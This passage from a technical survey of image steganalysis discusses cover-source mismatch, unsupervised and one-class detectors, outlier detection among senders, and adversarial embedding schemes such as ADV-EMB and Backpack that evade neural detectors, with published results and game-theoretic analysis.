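| Same quantisation tables only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
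| Mixture of eight sources (holistic) | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| One of eight sources for each image (atomistic) | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Source with the closest feature geometry (atomistic) | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The geometric method had worked very well on its own grid, but it did worse than the mixture for all three users. TADA was the most consistent, but its regret for the Canon user was still severe. The ranges come from batches with different shares of stego images.

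This comparison puts the mixture at a disadvantage. Every method had 1,000 training pairs, so the mixture had only 125 from each source, and holistic training usually needs a lot of data. All the detectors were linear classifiers using DCTR features, so the methods might have ranked differently with a neural network. The payload was also large, at 1 bpnzAC. In the main comparison of the 2024 experiments, with an earlier version of TADA and half the payload, accuracy for the Canon user was at most 56%, compared with 81% for a detector trained on that user's images. In further tests, other noise filters and training losses raised the 56% to 69%. For the Nikon user, accuracy in the main comparison was 62%, slightly below the 64% without adaptation.

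TADA needs several hundred images from a single pipeline, and its one linear filter can't reproduce resizing or strongly nonlinear processing. It also didn't converge reliably when the batch contained stego images, unless the researchers measured the noise only in patches unlikely to contain a message.

### How far to trust the review's ranking

The Flickr results conflict with the review by Mallet and colleagues, which ranks holistic training first, atomistic methods second and domain adaptation third. The review took results from eight papers and combined the relative regrets for each remedy. Most atomistic results had a relative regret of at most 1, meaning at most twice the error of a matched detector.

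The ranking is weak evidence that holistic training would do best in a direct comparison. The eight papers used different sources and detectors, so an approach could rank higher because its tests were easier. One of them, the EfficientNet study by Giboulot and colleagues, used mixtures that included every test source.

Relative regret also exaggerates small losses on easy sources, as it did in the review's comparison of causes. For the Canon camera in that study, the mixture's 0.3-point regret on heavily denoised images counts about eight times as much as its 6.0-point regret on images with default processing.

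Mallet and colleagues acknowledge that differences in error measures and in the selection of papers could bias the results. They also report that atomistic methods do better than holistic training when the set of possible sources is fixed, and worse when new sources can appear. This finding is more useful to a warden than the overall ranking, because the warden may know whether new sources can appear.

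### Checking a detector with a second message

A warden without labels may not notice that a remedy has failed. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2019) estimates a detector's error on unlabelled images by hiding a new message in each one. The warden then knows that the new version carries a message, even without knowing whether the original did.

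The method needs two detectors. Detector A separates covers from stego images as usual. Detector B separates images with one message from images with two. This is possible because a second message changes more pixels and sometimes changes the same pixel again, leaving that pixel 2 levels from its original value.

If A calls an image a cover, B should find one message after the second embedding. If A calls it stego, B should find two. In addition, A should always call the new version stego, and B should never find two messages in the original. Here are four possible sets of answers:

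| Image | A on original | A on new version | B on original | B on new version | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover | Stego | One | One | Yes |
| 2 | Stego | Stego | One | Two | Yes |
| 3 | Stego | Stego | One | One | No |
| 4 | Cover | Cover | One | One | No |

For image 3, A found a message in the original, so B should have found two in the new version. For image 4, A missed a message that the warden had just hidden.

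Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume that a detector guesses on the inconsistent images and gets half of them wrong. If $I$ of $N$ images are inconsistent, the predicted error is therefore $I/(2N)$. In the example it is $2/8$, or 25%, although four images are far too few for a reliable estimate.

They trained SRM detectors on BOSSbase and tested them on batches of 500 covers and 500 stego images. The messages used HILL, a content-adaptive scheme, at 0.4 bpp:

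| Test images | Inconsistent images | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSbase | 482 | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| BOWS2 | 873 | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| ALASKA | 950 | 47.5% | 48.1% |

Predictions for SRNet were similarly close. Across all the tests on uncompressed images with equal numbers of covers and stego images and a known payload, the largest gap was 5 percentage points.

The estimate is much less accurate for unbalanced batches, because the formula approximates the error on an evenly mixed batch. The detector classified nearly every image as stego. On a batch of 500 BOWS2 covers, the predicted error was 39.5% and the actual error was 89.2%. On a batch of 500 stego images, the predicted error was 47.8% and the actual error was only 1.4%. The predictions correctly indicated that the detector was almost useless, but a warden who relied on them when screening mostly innocent users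 would have greatly underestimated the false alarms.

The warden also needs to know the payload. When the images carried 0.4 bpp but the detectors had trained on 0.6 bpp, the predicted error was 18% and the actual error was 28%. When the detectors had trained on 0.2 bpp, the predicted error was too high, at 42% compared with an actual 28.5%.

Many inconsistencies don't prove a source mismatch. With matched BOSSbase images at 0.2 bpp, 709 of 1,000 were inconsistent because small messages are hard to detect. The warden also can't safely discard the inconsistent images and trust the rest. In the BOWS2 batch, the detector was wrong on 71% of the 127 images with consistent answers.

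### When a new image generator appears

These trials used photographs, so applying their results to generated images requires some inference. A holistic detector can analyse a new generator's images without identifying their source. It may do reasonably well if their noise resembles something in its training mixture. For example, detectors fine-tuned on one diffusion model beat the camera-trained detector on another model's images. If the noise is too different, the warden needs samples from the new generator and has to retrain the whole detector.

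To handle a new source, an atomistic system needs samples from it to train one more detector and to train the selector to recognise it. The existing detectors can stay unchanged. Until the update, the selector has to identify images that match none of its known sources, or it will pass them to an unsuitable detector. Identifying the generator may not be enough, since changing the settings or the final compression can create another source.

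For both approaches, samples are easier to get from a generator than from an unknown camera. If the model is public, the warden can produce thousands of clean images, hide messages in copies of them and train on the pairs. With a commercial service, the warden may have to pay for the images and guess the settings Alice used.

Domain adaptation can be done without knowing the generator or having access to it, but it needs a sizeable batch of the suspect's images. TADA in particular would probably work poorly, because it would have to use one small linear filter to turn camera noise into the output of a neural decoder. Starting from the images of a similar generator might work better, but the detector would still need retraining for each new pipeline.

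The warden can run the inconsistency check with existing detectors as soon as they have a batch of images from the new generator. The check could show that the detectors are unreliable on these images before anyone has collected clean samples, but the warden would still have to find out whether the generator, the compression or a small payload was responsible.

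## Detectors trained only on clean images

Most of the detectors described so far learned from both covers and stego images, so the warden had to know or guess the hiding method. A one-class detector learns only what covers look like and flags any image that differs too much from them. Covers are easy to collect, and such a detector might catch a hiding program its builders didn't know about. Researchers also call this novelty detection, the term Pevný and Fridrich used in 2008.

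### A boundary around the covers

*Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines* (Lyu and Farid, 2004) describes each image by 216 features. A wavelet transform splits each colour channel into details of different sizes and directions. Half of the features are the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of these details. The other half are the same four statistics for the errors in predicting each detail's strength from its neighbours in position, size, direction and colour.

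The one-class support vector machine then looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the training covers:

$$\min_{c,r,\xi}\; r^2+\frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2\le r^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ are the features of cover $i$, $n$ is the number of covers, $c$ is the centre of the sphere and $r$ is its radius. The function $\phi$ maps the features into a space with many more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to a curved boundary around the original features. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far cover $i$ lies outside the sphere. The constant $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how many covers may lie outside. A small $\nu$ increases the penalty for each cover outside, so the sphere grows to include more of them.

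One sphere can enclose a lot of empty space if the covers form several clusters, so Lyu and Farid also divided the covers into groups, fitted a sphere to each group, and flagged an image only if it lay outside every sphere. Using more spheres fit the training covers more tightly, but false alarms on new covers rose considerably with more than four spheres.

They trained on 32,000 covers and tested on another 8,000, plus 8,000 stego images from each of five hiding programs. The largest messages were 18.8 kilobytes, more than a fifth of the size of an average cover file. For comparison, they trained ordinary two-class detectors on stego images from one or two of the programs. This is the share of stego images that each detector found at the largest message size:

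| Hiding program | One-class, four spheres | Two-class, trained on Jsteg | Two-class, trained on Jsteg and F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jsteg | 65.7% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| OutGuess | 62.5% | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| F5 | 51.4% | 48.1% | 69.7% |
| JPHide | 58.3% | 38.9% | 64.4% |
| Steghide | 42.4% | 52.6% | 79.6% |
| False alarms | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The one-class detector was more consistent than the one trained only on Jsteg, and did better on F5 and JPHide. But at this message size, the detector trained on examples from two hiding programs did better than the one-class detector on all five programs, including the three not in its training data.

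With the smallest messages (0.3 kilobytes), the one-class detector found 12% to 15% of stego images, while the detector trained on two programs found 3% to 9%. Some of this difference may not be due to the messages. A single-sphere version of the one-class detector flagged 15.3% of Steghide images with the smallest message and 14.6% of those with a message about 64 times as large, compared with 0.1% of covers. It may have reacted to how Steghide rewrote the JPEG file, although Lyu and Farid kept the quality factor the same to limit such traces.

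All the covers were scanned film photographs from one website, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for other sources.

### Why distance from the average is a weak signal

Suppose covers have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and embedding shifts an image by 3 units in one direction. If that direction is known, a detector needs to measure images only along it. Covers then average 0 and stego images average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.5 gives an error rate of about 7%.

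A one-class detector doesn't know the direction. If it measures only the distance from the centre, it adds up the squares of all 100 features:

$$d^2=\sum_{i=1}^{100}x_i^2$$

For covers, this sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift adds $3^2=9$, so stego images average 109, with a standard deviation of about 15. The two groups overlap almost completely:

| Detector | Total error | Missed at 1% false alarms |
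|---|---|---|
| Knows the direction | 7% | 25% |
| Measures only the distance | 38% | 95% |

More features make detection harder, because the shift still adds 9 to the sum while the sum's standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is about 141 and the error is 49%. The distance includes every feature, whereas a two-class detector can give irrelevant ones a weight near zero.

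Real features are correlated, and a one-class detector can take this into account. This helps if embedding disturbs a combination of features that hardly varies among covers, such as A − B in the earlier two-feature example. But the 3-unit shift is already measured relative to the normal variation of covers, so rescaling the features can't make it larger.

The example also suggests why training on Jsteg and F5 helped Lyu and Farid detect messages hidden by other programs. If different programs shift the features in partly similar directions, a detector trained on examples from one program learns roughly which way the others shift them.

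Wang and colleagues train a detector without collecting any stego images. The detector is a neural network that hides one picture inside another and can run backwards to recover it. It also learns to return the cover itself when nothing is hidden. To check an image, they run the network backwards and compare the output with the input. A close match indicates a cover. During training, they also blend each stego image with its cover in random proportions to imitate hiding methods that make smaller changes.

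They trained and tested it on the same image collections as the existing detectors, against six hiding methods:

| Test collection | Accuracy across hiding methods |
|---|---|
| DIV2K | 98–100% |
| COCO | 81–91% |
| ImageNet | 77–87% |

Without the blending, accuracy against StegFormer on COCO fell from 81% to about 50%. The DIV2K results are probably too favourable, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using scores on that collection.

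On COCO, accuracy was within a percentage point of 90% for most of the hiding methods, which suggests that the detector found nearly all of their stego images and that most of its errors were false alarms. If so, it flagged nearly 20% of COCO covers and, by the same reasoning, about 25% of ImageNet covers. The detector also relies on the message being a picture hidden by a network similar to its own.

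### Comparing senders with one another

A warden who monitors a network can use other people's images as the reference. *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (Ker and Pevný, 2012) looked for the sender whose images differ most from everyone else's, and tested this on up to 4,000 users of a social network, with up to 200 images each. *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) later found that the method works reliably against some hiding programs available to non-experts.

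Pevný (2014), in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, describes the procedure. The detector calculates 274 features for each image and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then measures the distance between every pair of senders with maximum mean discrepancy, which in its simplest form compares their average features. Finally, it gives each sender $p$ a local outlier factor:

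$$\mathrm{LOF}(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\frac{\rho(q)}{\rho(p)}$$

$N(p)$ contains the $k$ senders closest to $p$, and $\rho$ is the density of senders around a point, roughly the inverse of the average distance to its neighbours. A sender about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs scores about 1, and one twice as far away scores about 2. Because the score is relative, a small group of senders with an unusual camera won't necessarily look suspicious if they are close to each other.

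The detector is much more powerful when it averages a sender's images than when it judges them one at a time. Suppose Alice sends 100 images from the 100-feature example, all containing hidden messages. The average of her images is still shifted by 3 units, but the standard deviation of each averaged feature is only 0.1. The squared distance from the centre is about 1 for an innocent sender, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and about 10 for Alice, so the detector can identify her without knowing the direction of the shift.

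In the main tests, the researchers randomly picked 100, 400 or 1,600 users with 100 images each and hid messages in one user's images. They repeated each test 500 times. When they hid the messages with the program F5, the detector identified the guilty sender once the payload exceeded about 0.15 bits per nonzero coefficient, measured over all 100 images.

Below that level, how Alice spread the message mattered. Against a detector that compared average features, she did best by filling as few images as possible. In the rescaled features, distortion grew more slowly than the payload, so a few full images shifted her average less than many lightly loaded ones. But versions of the distance that give more weight to large deviations in individual images did better against this strategy. Neither side has a single strategy that is best against every choice the other might make.

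More detailed features initially made the detector worse, as the 100-feature example would predict. Pevný reports tests with 7,850 features, 100 senders and an F5 payload of 0.1 bits per nonzero coefficient, packed into as few images as possible. These are the average ranks of the guilty sender, where 1 is perfect and 50.5 is guessing:

| How the researchers reduced the features | Average rank |
|---|---|
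| Main directions of variation, without stego images | 40.3 |
| Directions learned from F5 images | 1.6 |
| Directions learned from one of four other programs | 1.9–8.8 |

The last two rows use directions in which features change strongly with the payload but vary little among covers. Even directions learned from a program other than Alice's worked far better than none. The best version of this detector therefore needs some stego images, but they do not have to come from the program Alice uses.

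The method assumes that the warden knows who sent each image and that most senders are innocent. If many people used the same hiding program, they would no longer be outliers. The innocent senders' cover sources must also be fairly similar, because averaging removes differences between individual images but not between cameras. Pevný identifies the diversity of cameras and users as the main cause of false accusations. The tests were somewhat easier in this respect than tests on a network with mixed file formats would be, because the social network had saved every image at the same JPEG quality.

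A ranking also has no false-alarm rate. Some user ranks first even if nobody on the network is hiding anything, so the warden still needs a way to decide whether the top score is high enough to justify suspicion.

### Turning the suspect's images into training data

The warden can also avoid outside covers altogether. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2016), in *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets*, train a detector on the very images they want to classify. They hide one new message in every image of the suspect's batch, then hide another in the results. This gives three sets, in which each image has the following number of messages:

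| | Original batch | After one new message | After two new messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stego image | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The method trains a classifier to separate the original batch from the set with two new messages, which doesn't require knowing which originals are covers. Images in the original batch contain 0 or 1 messages and those in the other set contain 2 or 3, so the boundary should lie between 1 and 2. The classifier is then applied to the set with one new message. If an image falls on the lower side of the boundary, it has one message and its original was a cover; if it falls on the upper side, it has two and its original was already a stego image.

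The training images have the same scenes, camera and processing as the test images, so there is no cover-source mismatch. However, the warden must know the hiding method and the approximate payload. One-class detection doesn't require knowledge of the method, but it needs clean images from the right source.

The researchers tested the method on eight image collections against LSB matching, HUGO and WOW, another content-adaptive scheme. They used 500 features selected from SRM. In most cases, the method was more accurate than an ordinary SRM detector trained on BOSSbase, even on BOSSbase images. It also worked on a mixture of seven collections, with 79% accuracy against LSB matching at 0.1 bpp. One clear failure was against HUGO at 0.2 bpp on a collection of large photographs from a US government agency, where both detectors were close to guessing.

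The method can work with only a rough guess at the payload. In one test, the stego images carried five payloads from 0.05 to 0.25 bpp, and the researchers used 0.25 bpp for all the new messages. Accuracy was above 85% on three collections. If all the stego images have the same unknown payload, the warden can try several values and compare the results. When the guess is right, images that the method classifies as stego should resemble covers with one newly added message. In tests at 0.4 bpp, this comparison identified the correct payload for all three schemes.

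The method does poorly when the batch contains few stego images, as a real one often would. These results are for 125 BOSSbase covers with LSB matching at 0.1 bpp:

| Stego images in the batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 | 94% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 70% |

In another test, the batch contained 125 covers and no stego images, and the method classified only 26% of the covers correctly. The reason follows from the table of message counts. If every original has 0 messages, the last set has 2 and the boundary moves to about 1. Every image in the middle set has 1 message, so they all lie near the boundary and small differences determine how each is classified. A batch of only stego images would cause the same problem at 2 messages. The warden therefore has to establish that the batch contains some stego images before using the method to find them.

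### When an unusual image carries no message

A one-class detector responds to any difference from its training covers, and a new source often makes a larger difference than a hidden message does. In the 100-feature example, suppose a new phone shifts all its clean images by 10 units. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms on the original source, the distance detector would flag more than 99% of the phone's clean images, compared with about 5% of stego images from the original source, so most of its alarms could be caused by the change of phone rather than by hidden messages.

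AI-generated images provide good evidence that one-class models detect a change of source. In *Beyond Generation*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues added noise to photographs at nine levels, removed it with Stable Diffusion, and trained a network to tell the originals and the various restored copies apart, so that it would learn to recognise very small differences between images. They then used the network to extract features from 10,000 photographs, modelled these features as a mixture of six Gaussian distributions, and flagged any image that was very improbable under this model.

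Accuracy was between 95.5% and 96.4% on images from eight generators in the GenImage collection, although neither the network nor the mixture had trained on images that those generators made from scratch. In a second collection, accuracy was between 97.4% and 97.7% for ten versions of Stable Diffusion and related models. A steganalyzer trained only on photographs might similarly flag a picture from a new generator whether or not it carried a hidden message.

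The researchers set the same model's threshold to flag about 0.05% of the training photographs, but it appears to have flagged almost 5% of the new photographs in the second collection. Its accuracy there was nearly the same for all ten versions, which suggests that it caught almost every generated image and that most of its errors were false alarms.

They also fitted the mixture to photographs from COCO and tested it on GenImage, whose photographs come from ImageNet. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 93%. If the model still detected nearly all the generated images, its false-alarm rate rose from about 8% to 14%. The change in photographs alone therefore probably caused some of the false alarms.

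Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, used features closer to those of a steganalyzer. They applied 30 high-pass filters from SRM to small patches from 930,000 photographs and trained a network on the results to predict camera metadata such as the model, focal length and exposure time. They again fitted a Gaussian mixture to photographs alone and set a threshold that flagged less than 2% of the training photographs. Average accuracy was 89.3% on nine diffusion models and 71.7% on eight older generators. A detector can therefore use noise residuals, which steganalyzers also rely on, to detect a change of source without being trained on the new source.

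One-class models can also miss a change of source completely. In *Beyond Generation*, accuracy was 50% to 52% on images from three versions of ControlNet, which guides a diffusion model with an extra input such as a sketch. Zhong, Chen and colleagues then trained the network further on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, which raised accuracy on ControlNet images to between 95% and 97%. As with the hiding programs, the model learned which differences to detect from examples of a related source. Even after this training, accuracy was close to 50% on two sets of photographs that diffusion models had reconstructed.

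A detector can treat an anomaly as a reason to withhold judgement. Pevný describes a detector that combines a one-class model of covers with a one-class model of stego images. If only one model accepts an image, the detector assigns the image to that model's class. It returns "don't know" if neither model accepts the image, because the image is unlike anything in the training data, or if both do, because the evidence is contradictory.

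Ker and Pevný tested this on 9,000 photographs from each of nine users of a photo-sharing site. When they trained on one user's images and tested on another's, an ordinary two-class detector had a false-alarm rate of 16.5% and a missed-detection rate of 5.9%. The combined detector reduced these rates to 4.1% and 0.8%, but left 54% of the images unclassified. For 36%, the reason was that the image fit neither model. Even with matched images, it left 24% unclassified.

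## Tests against embedding designed to evade a known detector

The hiding schemes tested so far don't depend on which detector the warden uses. If Alice has a copy of that detector, she can choose her changes so that it classifies the stego image as a cover. Researchers call this adversarial embedding. It is a deliberate form of scheme mismatch, so the false-alarm rate stays the same, but the missed-detection rate can rise to nearly 100%.

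### How a detector's gradient helps the sender

A neural detector's score depends smoothly on the pixel values, so Alice can calculate its gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. Suppose that raising a certain pixel by 1 would raise the stego score by 0.002, and lowering it by 1 would reduce the score by the same amount. If the effects add up, changing 300 such pixels in the direction that lowers the score would take an image from 0.9 to 0.3.

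Adversarial examples against image-recognition networks work on the same principle, but their makers can alter any pixel. Alice can't alter pixels so freely because Bob has to be able to read the message. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that adding such a perturbation to a finished stego image can make extracting the message unreliable. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by perturbing the cover before embedding the message.

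Alice can also choose the direction of a pixel change to help evade the detector. In LSB matching, changing a pixel value of 142 to either 141 or 143 flips the last bit, so Bob reads the same message. Adversarial embedding assigns less distortion to the change that lowers the detector's score than to the opposite change. The usual code then hides the message with the lowest total distortion, and Bob can read it without knowing anything about the detector.

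Favouring one direction of change means that Alice needs more changes, because modern schemes also use the direction to carry information and each change then carries slightly less of the message. Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, found that for J-UNIWARD with a payload of 0.4 bpnzAC, the number of changed coefficients rose from 8.80% to 8.95% of the number of nonzero AC coefficients.

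### Effect on the target and on other detectors

Tang and colleagues' scheme, which later papers call ADV-EMB, targeted a 20-layer JPEG version of XuNet. They trained this detector on 250,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs, each 256 by 256 pixels with a JPEG quality of 75, and on the J-UNIWARD versions of those photographs. They tested ADV-EMB on other ImageNet photographs, using the target and two detectors with hand-designed features.

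These are the results at 0.4 bpnzAC. The researchers fixed the neural detector's threshold at 0.5, so its error can exceed 50%.

| Detector | Error on J-UNIWARD | Error on ADV-EMB | Error on ADV-EMB after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet (the target) | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| GFR | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| DCTR | 36.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

XuNet's missed-detection rate rose from 18.7% to 99.6% while its false-alarm rate stayed at 17.5%, so almost all the images it flagged were covers. At 0.1 bpnzAC, where detection was already much harder, the missed-detection rate rose from 42% to 93%.

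To check that the gradient was responsible, Tang and colleagues reversed it, giving lower embedding costs to changes that raised the stego score. XuNet's error was only 21.6%, so uneven embedding costs alone don't fool the detector.

GFR and DCTR also did slightly worse on ADV-EMB images, although Alice hadn't targeted them. Tang and colleagues suggest that evading a strong detector also preserves some of the cover's general statistics. As evidence, they found that the distance (maximum mean discrepancy) between covers and stego images in GFR's feature space was about 21% smaller for ADV-EMB than for J-UNIWARD, even though ADV-EMB changed more coefficients.

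### Retraining on the new stego images

A warden who knows about ADV-EMB can produce ADV-EMB images and retrain the detector on them. This reduced XuNet's error from 58.5% to 25.8%. When XuNet was trained the same way on ordinary J-UNIWARD, its error was 18.7%, so ADV-EMB still had an advantage of about 7 percentage points. ADV-EMB at 0.4 bpnzAC was about as hard to detect as J-UNIWARD at 0.3, so a sender could hide a third more data at the same risk. This benefit is much smaller than the 58.5% error before retraining suggests.

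The advantage also depends on restraint. ADV-EMB adjusts the costs of only as many coefficients as it needs to change the target's verdict on each image. Tang and colleagues compared this with adjusting a fixed share in every image:

| Coefficients with adjusted costs | Original detector's error | Retrained detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| None (J-UNIWARD) | 18.1% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
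| 30% | 52.3% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 18.7% |
| As few as necessary (ADV-EMB) | 58.5% | 25.8% |

When Alice adjusted half of the coefficients, she fooled the original detector almost as well, but retraining removed her entire advantage because the adjustments leave traces that a detector can learn. In another test, she adjusted the costs of 30% of the coefficients, at the same positions in every image. The retrained detector's error was 14.6%, so Alice would have been safer with plain J-UNIWARD.

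Alice can of course target the retrained detector next. Tang and colleagues simulated five rounds of this contest:

| Round | Error of the detector Alice targeted | Error after the warden retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 23.2% |

Whoever moved last had a large advantage. The retrained detector's error also fell slightly over the rounds, so repeatedly targeting the newest detector didn't make Alice's images safer against the next one.

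### Using a detector the sender didn't target

If the warden doesn't know that Alice uses adversarial embedding, retraining isn't an option, so an untargeted detector can be the better choice. On ADV-EMB images, GFR's error rose by 5 percentage points and DCTR's by 2, compared with 40 for XuNet. But GFR's error was already high, and a retrained XuNet had a lower error (25.8%) than GFR (35.3%).

Detectors that use hand-designed features aren't immune either. ASO, an earlier hiding scheme, targeted an ensemble of linear classifiers that used SPAM features. Evasion methods also differ in how well they transfer to other detectors. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, note that standard feature-based detectors find Zhang and colleagues' stego images more easily than those of ADV-EMB. *Natias* (2024) describes one of the later schemes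 meant to improve transfer to detectors that the sender doesn't have.

A warden can also keep the detector secret. This denies Alice its exact gradient, but she can train a substitute and hope that it has similar weaknesses. Tang and colleagues' results don't show how well a substitute would work against a secret network of the same design, because their untargeted detectors were of a very different kind. Published detectors such as those in Aletheia can't be kept secret, since anyone can download the network and calculate its gradient.

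### When neither side knows the other's choice

In Tang and colleagues' rounds, each side sees the other's latest move before responding. In practice, Alice and the warden often have to choose without that knowledge. Game theory studies such situations, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

In *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, Schöttle and Böhme (2015) applied game theory to content-adaptive embedding. They point out that researchers had long considered such embedding safer than spreading changes at random, but had rarely tested it against a warden who anticipates where the changes will be. If the sender always changes the most textured pixels, for example, the warden can concentrate on them, so the sender may do better by sometimes changing others.

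Shi and colleagues studied adversarial embedding in the same way. They used S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp on BOSSbase, with the original XuNet for pixel images as the target. Alice chooses the share of pixels whose costs she adjusts. The warden chooses a share too, makes stego images with it and trains a detector on them. This is the percentage of stego images missed for some of these choices, together with the false-alarm rates implied by the reported errors:

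| Alice's share | Detector trained on 0% | Trained on 5% | Trained on 10% | Trained on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain S-UNIWARD) | 24% | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% | 36% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | 18% | 23% | 4% | about 0% |

The detector trained on a share of 50% is almost perfect against Alice's strongest embedding in this table, but misses every plain S-UNIWARD image. Retraining only on adversarial images can therefore leave the warden unable to detect the scheme the original detector was built for. A detector trained on a share of 5% makes more mistakes in its best case, but does not fail as badly against any embedding in the table.

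#### What an equilibrium error means

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, which can include random choices, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game, the equilibrium error is the average error when both sides follow such strategies. The warden can keep the average error from rising above this value, and Alice can keep it from falling below, as long as both stay within the options the game allows.

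Shi and colleagues found no equilibrium without random choices. In the one they calculated for their finer set of options, Alice uses plain S-UNIWARD for 77% of her images and adjusts 90% of the pixels' costs in the other 23%. The warden chooses between detectors trained on shares of 5% and 6%, with probabilities of 55% and 45%:

| | Detector trained on 5% | Detector trained on 6% |
|---|---|---|
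| Misses on plain S-UNIWARD | 30% | 44% |
| Misses with 90% adjusted | 52% | 17% |
| Misses on Alice's mixture | 35% | 38% |
| False alarms | 23% | 20% |
| Average error | 29% | 29% |

Both detectors have an error of 29% on Alice's mixture, so the warden has no reason to prefer either. Because the warden chooses between them at random, Alice's two embedding methods each succeed about 36% of the time, and she has no reason to prefer one over the other. If the warden always used the detector trained on 5%, Alice could raise the missed-detection rate to 52% by adjusting 90% of the costs in every image. If the warden always used the other detector, she could evade it 44% of the time with plain S-UNIWARD.

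Without adversarial embedding, the error was 20.9%, so having the option to use it gained Alice about 8 percentage points. That is far less than the 38 points she would gain if she adjusted every pixel's costs and the warden kept using the original detector.

The 29% equilibrium error depends on the options in the game, so it isn't a general limit on detection. With a coarser set, the error was 30.8%. The warden also had to train each detector on a single share. When Shi and colleagues let the warden train one detector on a mixture of shares, the error on Alice's equilibrium strategy fell from 30.8% to 20.7% in the coarser game, but only from 29.0% to 28.8% in the finer one. Alice couldn't respond to the new detector, so these lower figures may be too favourable to the warden.

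### The min-max game and Backpack

Before sending anything, Alice can also train detectors herself and choose stego images that evade them. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which she alternates between producing stego images and training detectors to find them, keeping all the detectors. For each cover, she scores each candidate stego image by the detector most likely to catch it, then chooses the candidate with the lowest score. The method is called "min-max" because it minimises the maximum score across detectors.

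The original version produced its candidate images with ADV-EMB, which targets one detector at a time. *Backpack* (Bernard, Bas and colleagues, 2022) reports that these images often evaded only the newest detector, while older ones still detected them. A warden could therefore have caught Alice by keeping the old detectors in use.

Backpack repeatedly adjusts the embedding costs to lower the highest score from any detector in the set, while keeping the message length fixed. Real embedding changes are whole numbers, which don't provide a useful gradient, so Backpack uses a smooth approximation to adjust the costs and then checks the result on real changes.

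Backpack can also coordinate changes across an image. J-UNIWARD assigns equal costs to increasing and decreasing a coefficient, so on average the changes cancel and show no consistent pattern between coefficients. Backpack assigns unequal costs, which can make related coefficients tend to change together in particular directions. This may help it imitate the dependencies in a real picture.

#### Errors of retrained detectors

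Bernard and colleagues tested both methods on BOSSbase photographs of 512 by 512 pixels at JPEG quality 75 and 0.4 bpnzAC. Alice used only XuNet detectors in her simulated game. The table gives the errors after seven rounds for XuNet and three other kinds of detector, trained on the resulting stego images:

| Detector | J-UNIWARD | Min-max with ADV-EMB | Min-max with Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet (targeted) | 7.5% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
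| SRNet | 6.0% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DCTR | 16.2% | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| GFR | 10.0% | 25.8% | 31.5% |

Even after retraining, XuNet was close to guessing on Backpack images. SRNet's error was only 15.6%, so the messages had left traces that XuNet couldn't learn to use. *Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions*, by Bernard, Bas and colleagues, defines a scheme's security as the error of the best detector in the set under consideration. By that standard, Backpack raised the error from 6.0% to 15.6%. This is a substantial gain for Alice, since the error more than doubled, but it is far smaller than the 40-point rise for XuNet.

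Alice can include more kinds of detector in her game, but this takes more computing time. When Bernard and colleagues used XuNet, SRNet and EfficientNet together, Backpack took about 16 minutes per image on a powerful graphics card by the third round. That would be impractical for thousands of images but not for a few important messages.

#### A clue that is hard to remove

At JPEG quality 100, a detector can examine the rounding errors left by decompression, as the winners of the ALASKA contest did. Bernard and colleagues trained a XuNet on these errors. Against J-UNIWARD at only 0.1 bpnzAC, it misclassified 3 of 5,000 stego images and none of the covers, an error of 0.03%. They considered this detector too hard to evade at that payload, so they reduced the payload to 0.01 bpnzAC.

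At the lower payload, four rounds with Backpack raised the detector's error from 6% to 36%. Alice could therefore largely evade even this kind of detector, but only with a very short message.

In an earlier test of Backpack, at quality 100 and 0.4 bpnzAC, an ordinary XuNet had an error of 16.9% on J-UNIWARD images, 26.5% on images from the min-max method with ADV-EMB, and 37.3% on Backpack images. A detector based on rounding errors would probably have detected most of those messages, since it was almost perfect against J-UNIWARD at a quarter of that payload. A high error from the kind of detector a scheme was designed to evade is therefore weak evidence that the scheme is secure.

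### Learning the embedding costs

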